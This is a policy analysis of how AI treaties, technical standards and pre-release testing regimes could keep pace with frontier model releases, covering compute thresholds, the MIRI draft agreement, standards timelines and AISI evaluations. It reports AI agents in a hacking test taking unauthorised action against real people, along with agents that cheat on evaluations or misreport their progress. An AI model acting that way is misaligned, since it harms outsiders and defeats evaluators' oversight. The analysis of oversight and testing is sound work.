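Suppose an agreement requires outside testing before release for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. On 1 January 2027, the agreement's technical body finds that developers can now reach the same capability with a third of the computation, so it proposes lowering the threshold to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A change of this size is realistic for one year, since Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year.

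The table assumes that members meet on 1 July 2027, that they all want to act quickly, and that an ordinary amendment takes as long to ratify as the London amendment did. The last row uses the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues propose.

| Procedure | Earliest date the new threshold applies | Flagship releases by one developer before then | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | August 2029 | 14 | Each country, for itself |
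| Technical annex (CWC) | 27 December 2027 | 5 | Any country can force a conference vote |
| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | January 2028 | 5 | Over a third of those voting, or half of either group |
| Tacit acceptance (SOLAS) | January 2029 | 11 | Over a third of members, or those with half the tonnage |
| Provisional application | 1 July 2027 | 2 | Each country, for itself |
| Executive agreement | 31 January 2027, if talks take 30 days | 0 | Either government |
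| Superintelligence draft | 1 January 2027, for 30 days | 0 | The United States or China, after 30 days |

The environmental and shipping procedures would therefore be too slow if copied unchanged. With tacit acceptance, the new threshold would be two years out of date when it took effect, and by then developers might need only a ninth of the computation it specified.

But most of that time consists of notice periods, which negotiators can shorten. Shipowners may need a year or more to refit a fleet, whereas a developer that already submits some models for testing could submit another within weeks. An AI agreement could allow 30 days' notice, 14 days for objections and 14 days to prepare, for a total of 58 days, slightly less than the current release interval. Governments would have less time to find mistakes in the proposal, and countries that must change their own laws first could miss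 the deadline.

A schedule written into the treaty would make most revisions unnecessary. The threshold could fall by two-thirds every January unless members voted to stop it, much as the Montreal Protocol sets future cuts years in advance. But progress isn't smooth, so a fixed schedule could fall behind. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. Members would still need an emergency procedure for a jump like that.

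### The draft superintelligence agreement

The most detailed attempt to combine these devices for AI comes from MIRI. Its researchers want to halt, possibly for decades, progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Many existing models used more than the upper limit, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

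A technical body would run the system, supervised by an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change a training threshold, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. Each change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and any council member could veto approval. The technical body could also test models trained within the limits to check whether the limits still worked.

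The draft's emergency limit would lapse after 30 days, but either country could still block large runs after that. Every run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. Otherwise, a developer could wait for the old limit to return and then, by the draft's own figures, carry out a 10²⁴ FLOP run in just over a day on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If Beijing vetoed a lower threshold that Washington wanted, the American inspector could still turn down the runs it was meant to stop. In effect, either country could tighten the rules at once, but both would have to agree to loosen them. This makes the draft fast in an emergency, but it also lets each rival hold up the other's permitted work.

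The draft also restricts research into better training methods, so that the thresholds need changing less often. Without this restriction, the same amount of computation would produce a more capable model each year. The restriction would ease the revision problem but require a very large sacrifice, and an agreement that allowed frontier development to continue could not use it.

Changes to the main articles would need consensus on the council. A review conference would meet every three years, compared with every five for the NPT, and Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be even shorter.

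Scher and colleagues also describe one possible path, without dates, for countries to join the system in stages. First, the United States and China would issue a joint declaration and begin research on verification. Next, they would set up secure channels, exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential systems, and notify each other of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used, before turning the results into a formal agreement that other countries could join.

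Once the agreement took effect, governments would register the largest groups of chips first. Clusters equivalent to more than 10,000 H100s would come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters, down to 16 chips, would take two years. The two-year schedule contradicts the draft's main text, which requires countries to find and register every covered cluster within 120 days. Negotiators would have to extend that deadline or raise the minimum size, or many countries would unintentionally break the agreement in its first few months.

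Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. But governments that reject a halt could still include the proposal's 30-day emergency power in a milder agreement, such as one that only required testing.

### What faster rule-making costs in consent

The standard objection to all these shortcuts is that they bind countries to rules they never approved. The superintelligence draft is an extreme case. If India joined without a seat on the executive council, the United States and China could amend any article, and the change would bind India as soon as the two agreed. India could send recommendations, but the council could ignore them. To leave, India would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its covered chip clusters. It would also remain exposed to sabotage or military action if other members had credible evidence that it was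 building superintelligence.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely. Its council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the treaty's parties elect. If they can't reach consensus on an emergency change within 24 hours, a majority decides. This would give smaller countries more say without slowing decisions much, but they could outvote the United States and China on limits that mostly affect American and Chinese companies, which neither power seems likely to accept. A veto for the two leading AI powers may be needed to get them to join, even though it makes the agreement less fair to everyone else.

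Delegation can also cause trouble in national courts. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members about the pesticide methyl bromide was a political commitment, not enforceable law in the United States. This was partly because letting an international body make American law would raise constitutional problems. An AI threshold set in the same way might bind the United States internationally without giving its regulators the power to enforce it at home. Congress could prevent this by authorising a regulator in advance to adopt revised thresholds.

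The objection is strong, but leaving an outdated threshold in place also fails to respect countries' consent. A government that accepts a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP presumably does so because it wants outsiders to test the most dangerous models. If developers can build equally dangerous models with a ninth of the computation two years later, the same threshold no longer covers all the models that government wanted tested.

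Negotiators could limit what they delegate and still keep most of the speed. For example, the treaty could let the technical body set the threshold anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, with a public explanation and a short period for objections. Parliaments would approve that range when they ratified the treaty. If the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a tenfold range would last about two years before members had to agree on a new one. Raising the threshold above the range, banning new activities or allowing new kinds of inspection would still require every country's consent.

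### Diplomacy in late 2026

Four diplomatic initiatives are under way, and none yet has a published way for one country to check another's compliance.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed the clearest deadline. On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He called for independent oversight, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

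The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). That wording describes evaluating AI systems, not checking whether countries keep their promises. The framework could cover both, but Guterres has not proposed who would check compliance or what access they would have.

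A developer would release five or six flagship models before the deadline. New START is the only agreement in the table that went from formal talks to signature within a year, and its two parties already had a working inspection system to adapt. A broad statement of principles is realistic by November 2027, but a treaty with new verification methods is not, unless governments do much of the technical work in parallel.

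The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The testing promise might produce useful evidence about some models, but a company could keep it while deciding for itself when testing is appropriate.

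The US-China dialogue includes the two countries that matter most. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed to the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents during President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in late September. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

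After the meeting, Bessent reported one substantive result, that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He described no way to verify compliance. Verification would be very hard, because a human who approves an AI system's recommendation may have had no real part in the decision.

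Shared testing methods and an incident channel fall within the first two stages of MIRI's plan. They could make later verification easier, but they are not verification because each side still decides what to tell the other. Donald Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to the longer report on Bessent's remarks (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). However, the presidents met three times in 2026, and only two months passed between the last two meetings. If the dialogue keeps up that pace, the two governments could discuss a threshold about as often as developers release models.

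Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham first announced in September that Britain would seek a deal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids British rules that clash with a later agreement, but if the talks drag on, Britain could have neither an agreement nor a law.

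*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: humans should be able to control AI and notice when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The third aim goes further than the Paris Call's qualified promise, because it would give outsiders a way to check companies. The announcement doesn't explain how China would know that the experts checking an American company were independent, or how the United States would know the same about experts checking a Chinese company.

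*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that both the United States and China need to take part in the effort. That will be difficult. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Britain could go ahead with a smaller group, as France did, but most frontier developers would then be in countries outside the agreement.

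The compact may get technical detail sooner than the other initiatives. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish proposals for new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If the proposals are specific enough to test a model against, governments could start trying them out while negotiating the rest.

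## Writing the technical standards

A treaty can require a safety test without explaining how to run it, so inspectors from different countries also need a technical standard, a shared written method for measuring the same thing in the same way.

Suppose an agreement forbids the release of any model that succeeds at more than half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 10% chance of completing each task on any one attempt. Two honest inspectors could disagree about whether to block its release. An American inspector who allows one attempt per task will record a success rate of about 10% and let the release proceed. A Chinese inspector who allows ten attempts, and counts a task as solved if any of them works, will record about 65% and block it.

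Counting compute raises the same problem. Chips in a training run rarely reach their maximum speed. If the 10,000 chips in the earlier example ran for 30 days at 40% of their maximum speed, an inspector who counts only useful operations gets about 10²⁵ FLOP, while one who multiplies the maximum speed by the hours of use gets 2.6 × 10²⁵.

### The stages of an international standard

Most international standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. They have a joint committee on AI. The table shows the normal time limits in their latest joint rules (ISO/IEC, 2026).

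| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start; two-thirds must agree, and normally at least four or five must supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if shortened |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | Members comment on the draft, sometimes more than once | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
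| Approval | National bodies vote on a final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

With one committee draft, these periods add up to about 44 weeks, not counting drafting, revisions or paperwork between stages. A developer would release four flagship models in that time. A committee that started with a finished draft could shorten the first vote and skip the committee stage. If the enquiry vote then led to no technical changes, the committee could skip the approval vote too. Even then, it would need 20 weeks of voting and up to six more for publication.

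ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months of joining the work programme, though they can grant one extension of up to a year. An older ISO planning chart also has 18- and 24-month tracks, but even 18 months is long enough for eight flagship releases.

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, took longer than that. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal audits. The project had started by 7 September 2020, the date of the *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2020). ISO/IEC (2023) set a due date of 26 August 2023, but the vote on the final draft ran from 6 October to 1 December. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December, 39 months after the business plan and almost four months late.

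The final vote and publication took only 73 of those roughly 1,200 days. Even the full 44 weeks in the table would be about a quarter of the total, so shorter votes alone would not have made the project fast. Most of the time probably went to drafting and settling comments. A verifier would save more time by bringing the committee a method that testers had already tried.

Adopting a finished standard is much quicker than writing one. The European standards bodies submitted ISO/IEC 42001 for enquiry on 20 November 2025, according to the record for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2026), published the European version on 7 May 2026, less than six months later.

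### The delay to Europe's AI standards

The European Union has tried to write AI standards in time for a legal deadline. Its AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, but leaves much of the technical detail to "harmonised" standards. If a company follows one of these standards, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The European Commission first checks each standard against the law and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

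In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), their joint AI committee, JTC 21, missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. Smith lists several causes: the work was complex, the standards bodies had few resources, the law contained requirements that no existing standard covered, and an unusually large and varied committee had to reach consensus.

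CEN and CENELEC then took emergency measures. On 30 September 2025 their technical boards stopped registering new AI projects not directly linked to the Commission's request, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. Two weeks later the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. They also let the committee skip the final vote on any standard that passed its public enquiry. JTC 21 later presented a calendar with strict time limits for settling comments (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025).

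Skipping the final vote meant that a country could point out a real mistake in a draft and still see it in the published standard. If a draft passed, JTC 21 would publish it and leave the comments from the enquiry for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

The measures helped get one standard finished. EN 18286, on quality management, came out in the summer of 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*. The Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026)), 41 months after the original request. The other requested standards were still in development that month. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists drafts on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity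 among them. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to finish the standards by the last quarter of 2026, but most will probably miss that date too.

In May 2026, the EU adopted an amendment that postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. An international agreement that made testing depend on an unfinished standard could stall in the same way.

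None of these standards was written for frontier models. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. If it requested them now and the first took another 41 months, that standard would arrive in May 2030. The Commission has proposed reforms to cut the average time for European standards in all fields from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In four years, a developer would release about 22 flagship models.

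### Faster routes

For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on a Code of Practice instead. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, joined the drafting, which began on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. They took comments on three drafts, published in November, December and March. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, just over nine months after drafting began and ten weeks after its deadline. The Commission endorsed it in August.

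The Code was faster partly because it left difficult decisions to companies. Its safety chapter, which also covers access for outside testers, tells each developer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies can judge the same danger by different criteria. The wording also needed explaining. In October 2026, 15 months after the final text, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered an interpretation and checklist for the provisions on who within a company is responsible for managing risk.

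The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, worked at a similar pace on its guidance for generative AI. President Joe Biden ordered the guidance on 30 October 2023, and NIST published it on 26 July 2024 after a public comment period. More than 2,500 people had joined its working group, but NIST alone decided on the final text. Leaving the decision to one agency saves time, but Beijing is unlikely to treat a US agency's document as neutral. The guidance is also vulnerable to changes in American politics. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration later told NIST to revise the broader risk framework that the guidance supplements.

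ISO and IEC have their own faster routes, such as the technical specification, which is meant for subjects still under development and needs no enquiry vote. But the opening vote alone can take longer than the gap between frontier releases. The vote on whether to start work on ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568* (2024) was due to run for 85 days, from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025. For another AI specification, ISO planned a year between the committee's consultation and publication.

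A publicly available specification can be much quicker. If another organisation has already published a suitable document, the committee chair can put it to an eight-week vote, and a simple majority is enough. The testing standards that AISI plans to propose could take this route if they are complete enough to use. However, ISO and IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject, so American and Chinese testers could each get approval for a different method and be no closer to comparable results.

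| Route | Time | Who takes part | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ISO/IEC standard (42001) | At least 39 months | Experts from national bodies, which vote | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| Harmonised EU standard (EN 18286) | 41 months | European national bodies, with the Commission checking the result | Presumption of conformity |
| EU Code of Practice | 9 months | Nearly 1,000 participants, led by independent experts | Voluntary; signatories can use it to show compliance, but without the presumption |
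| ISO/IEC technical specification | 16 to 20 weeks of voting, plus drafting | Committee members, by two-thirds majority | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC publicly available specification | 8 weeks of voting for an existing text | Committee members, by simple majority | Voluntary; lasts up to six years |
| International workshop agreement | Often under a year | Anyone who joins an open workshop | Voluntary; lasts up to six years |
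| NIST guidance on generative AI | 9 months | Public working group; NIST decides | Voluntary |

The fast routes produce voluntary documents, but that matters less for a treaty than for a domestic law, because governments could make any of these documents binding by agreeing to use it. A publicly available specification looks like the best starting point for a joint US-Chinese method, provided both countries' testers have tried the method before the vote. The vote would give other countries a say and add little more than two months.

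### Keeping the tests separate from the procedure

No route in the table is fast enough to produce a new standard for every model, but most of the text would not need to change from one model to the next. An inspector will always need to know which version of a model the testers used, which tools it had, how many attempts it made and who scored the answers. The format for reporting those facts can stay the same for years. So can organisational duties like those in the Code of Practice, which requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risk.

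Specific benchmarks and score thresholds can go out of date between one model release and the next. If a standard had required extra checks at a score of 30% on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.1 would have been well below the threshold and Fable 5.2 well above it. The score would still be meaningful, but the threshold would no longer distinguish one new model from the next. A benchmark also stops being useful once every new model gets nearly everything right.

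The solution is to put the lasting parts in a core standard and the tests in a separate register. Under an existing ISO and IEC drafting convention, when a standard cites another document, the latest edition applies unless the citation gives a date, in which case only the edition with that date applies. The core standard could therefore require inspectors to use "the current test register" and would not need amending when a test changes.

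The register would need faster procedures than the core. ISO/IEC let committees maintain some standards as databases, whose entries they can change one at a time. Preparing a change normally takes up to four weeks, and experts then have eight weeks by default to comment, so a change can take 12 weeks to reach the validation vote, longer than the typical interval between releases. Committees can cut the comment period to four weeks. They can also ask for a maintenance agency, a group designated to keep a document up to date, and ISO and IEC can delegate some authority over changes to it. A group of AI institutes could serve as the agency, perhaps through the International Network, which already produces consensus documents on testing but does not include China. The agency could give governments 14 days to object to a new test, the same period suggested earlier for compute thresholds.

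Test questions should stay out of the public register, since developers could train on them. The register could instead contain a description of each test and a cryptographic hash of its questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors in two countries could then confirm that they had used the same questions without publishing them.

Frequently replacing tests makes it harder to compare models over time. If one model scores 40% on the old test and its successor scores 30% on a new one, nobody can tell from those scores which is more dangerous. Testers would have to run both tests on at least one model before retiring the old one, which adds work just when they are busiest.

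The core standard would need updating too, though less often. A procedure written for chatbots that answer single questions would be a poor guide to testing agents that work for hours with software tools. ISO and IEC require a review of a new standard within five years, but a review every two years would be safer for frontier AI.

### Who writes the quick standards

Critics object that when standards are written quickly, the companies they bind end up writing them. Developers have the technical staff to join a drafting group at short notice, but a consumer group or small country may not. A company could push for a pass mark its next model is sure to meet, or for a test that makes its products look better than they are.

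Europe's experience gives the objection some support. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman has since examined a complaint about the committee's transparency and mix of experts. In November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Campaigners also complained that developers had separate workshops with the experts drafting the Code of Practice.

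CEN and CENELEC reply that their small drafting group only prepared texts, which then went to the full working groups and a public enquiry. But they had also decided to leave comments on successful drafts until the next version, which weakens that safeguard. The Code's defenders can point out that independent experts wrote it and that Meta refused to sign. Meta's refusal suggests the companies did not get everything they wanted, but it isn't conclusive, because most other leading American developers did sign.

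Companies can also have too much influence over standards that are written slowly. They were already prominent in JTC 21 before the emergency measures, when it was years into its work. A long process may even favour them, since they can pay staff to attend meetings for years. Excluding them would also remove the people who know the models best and can spot a test that is easy to game.

The more important safeguard is to separate advice from decisions. Developers could propose tests and comment on drafts, but government testers with no financial stake would choose the benchmarks and pass marks. The testers would publish the companies' comments along with their own replies. Public money could pay for independent experts to take part. Each new test could expire after six months unless the testers renewed it, so a bad choice made in a hurry would not last for years.

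## Testing a model before it is released

Even with an agreed standard and a register of tests, someone still has to run the tests on each model before its release. The developer usually decides how long outside testers get, and in 2025 some got a week or less. Europe and the United States now aim for about a month. Whether a month is enough depends on what the testers need to find out and how much they prepared before receiving the model.

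### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins with an agreement on access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to demand a model and relies on developers' goodwill. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, its testers need both the version customers will get and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. With only the customer version, a tester may not be able to tell whether a model is unable to explain how to make a nerve agent or is refusing to.

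Testers can also ask to see inside the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three depths of access. A black-box tester sends prompts and reads the answers. A grey-box tester also sees some internal data, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, and can train the model further. A white-box tester sees all of the model's internal calculations. Deeper access gives more reliable results but makes it easier to steal the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update. But version numbers are a poor guide to whether an update is minor, as the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 showed.

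Next, the testers set up a secure environment, which must prevent the model from being stolen or harming outsiders. AISI gives each company and each test a code name and limits access to a list of named staff. Protecting outsiders has proved harder. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its testers had given AI agents a hacking challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

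AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It tightened internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designed them. It could not resume most of its testing until around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The interruption lasted about two months, roughly the interval between model releases, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 midway through. An international scheme would need at least two institutes able to run the same dangerous tests, so that one could continue if the other had to stop.

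Once the model is running, testers try to draw out its full ability, a step known as elicitation. They try different prompts, give the model software tools, train it on similar tasks and look for ways around its safeguards. A new model may respond best to methods that did not help with the previous one. Testers also need to keep their practice tasks separate from the test tasks, or they will tune the model to those tasks and overestimate its ability.

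Tests range from short questions to attacks on simulated computer networks. In a "capture the flag" task, for example, an agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Human experts also probe the model by hand. In an uplift study, testers compare people using the model with people using only existing tools, such as a search engine. These studies come closest to measuring how much a model would help a criminal, but they are slow and need careful design.

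Some answers are easy to grade, such as whether an agent found hidden text. For open-ended answers, experts write a marking guide, and a second AI model applies it. The experts then mark a sample themselves to check the AI's grades.

A pass rate can still leave out important information. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* gives the example of two models that solve the same share of tasks, although one is more likely to take disruptive actions or misreport its progress. Software bugs and cheating can also distort scores. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the records of what the agents did, or search them with software, before they can trust the scores.

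Testers compare a model's score with human performance to judge what the score means. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models going from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, which need less than a year of experience, to expert-level tasks in 2025, which typically need more than ten years. A government minister can understand that more easily than a change in a benchmark score. But testers have to recruit people and time them on the tasks before a model arrives, because there is no time to do so afterwards.

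AISI writes much of its report in advance too. Before it receives a model, its staff agree on the methods, scoring and general form of the results, a practice scientists call preregistration. This saves time and makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards. After testing, they add the results, check them and report to the developer before release.

### How long testing takes and what it costs

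AISI divides its tests into three tiers, with more intensive work only when an earlier tier gives reason for concern.

| Tier | Methods | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1 to 2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored elicitation, new attack methods and some expert testing | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with an uplift study | Several weeks |

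These durations were AISI's targets in 2024. If all goes well, the first two tiers take two to four weeks, which fits within a 30-day window. That would leave two to 16 days for an elevated test, which is usually too little because the test takes several weeks.

Publication dates give a rough idea of recent practice. AISI published its cyber test results for GPT-5.5 within two weeks of the model's release in April 2026. It published results from alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) that included an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 two days after Opus 4.5 came out. It published a comparison of GLM-5.2 with other models three to five weeks after GLM-5.2's release, and could test that model without anyone's permission because its weights are open. These dates don't show how long the tests took, since AISI had access to some of the models before release and may have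 held back finished results.

METR published its review of Anthropic's risk report 113 days after the date it covered. For this review, METR had to judge an argument about risk rather than run a prepared set of tests. Governments should allow weeks for a narrow test and months for a judgement of this kind.

Computing costs depend on the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose testers run 78 tasks ten times each and pay an average of $2 per million tokens. Computing would cost at most $3,900 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and at most $78,000 with a limit of 50 million. Even the larger sum is small for a government, but it covers only one model and one type of danger, and excludes the testers' salaries.

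Testers may find it harder to get enough time than enough money. If an agent processes 1,000 tokens a second, including text it rereads, an attempt that uses 50 million tokens takes 14 hours and one that uses a billion takes almost 12 days. A tester with a week's access could not finish the longer attempt on any budget, because adding machines lets testers run more attempts at once but doesn't make a single attempt faster.

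### How much time testers get

Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days. They argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer access takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

The table compares several windows with the 69 days between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

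| Arrangement | Window | Share of a 69-day interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 in 2025 | A week or less | 10% or less |
| AI companies' request for the US order | 14 days | 20% |
| EU Code of Practice | At least 20 business days for most models | 41% or more |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | Up to 43% |
| Earlier draft of the US order | 90 days | 130% |

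The European window is at least 20 business days, while the American window is at most 30 days, so a US developer could offer a week and still comply with the order. The American window also ends when the developer plans to give the model to its first outside partners, which could be weeks before general release. The government could keep testing during that limited release if the developer agreed.

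A government team that needed 30 days to test each model would spend up to 43% of its time on this one developer. If three developers released models at the same pace, the team would have an average of 1.3 models to test at once. If faster research cut the interval between releases to 35 days, the team would be testing that one developer's models 86% of the time. If the interval fell to 23 days, each new model would arrive before the team had finished testing the last one.

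A fixed wait doesn't have to reduce the number of releases. If developers hold every model for 30 days, customers get each one a month later, but the time between releases stays at 69 days. The wait does put participating companies at a disadvantage, because a rival that refuses to wait gains up to a month. That is a large advantage when a developer replaces its best model after little more than two months. A voluntary scheme is therefore least likely to include the companies most determined to stay ahead.

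### The US framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models that are unusually good at hacking. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they met the deadline. The framework therefore took less than one release interval to write, much faster than any treaty or international standard. It was easier, though, because one government wrote rules that no company had to accept. A finished framework also doesn't mean that a first test has been completed.

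Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies develop a classified test of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The order says that nothing in its section on this procedure authorises mandatory licensing or approval, so a bad result gives the government no new power to stop a release.

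The White House has not published the framework. People familiar with it told Axios' *Scoop* that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It would probably leave out many companies with less advanced models. During the review, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict employees' access and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release. Officials would review the models jointly, with no single office in charge.

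The framework also excludes open-weight models and explicitly avoids restricting them after release. Testing before release matters most for these models because nobody can undo an open-weight release.

Including open-weight models would not have covered most of the strongest ones, because they come from Chinese companies that would have little reason to volunteer. The US government tests some of these models after release. For example, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, according to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the institute's new name. AISI has found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so tests of closed models still give some warning about open ones.

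Another problem is that the standards behind the tests are classified, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes independent assessors from research centres the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which wouldn't depend on AI companies for money.

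The Federation admits that outside assessors would add time. They could avoid much of that delay by examining the tests between one model and the next, leaving the 30 days for running them. The objection would still matter to foreign governments, because they can't judge a pass mark they aren't allowed to see.

### Four ways to finish sooner

Automation saves the most time. AISI's light tests run hundreds or thousands of tasks without a person talking to the model, and AISI has published a tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate of the model's score is precise enough. If the pass mark is 50% and a model has solved 95 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, running another 900 is very unlikely to change whether it passes.

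Stopping early is riskier when testers are looking for rare behaviour. In the July incident, agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs. A tester who checked only ten of those runs at random would have had about a 40% chance of missing it. Automated tests also don't reflect how people use models, and AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

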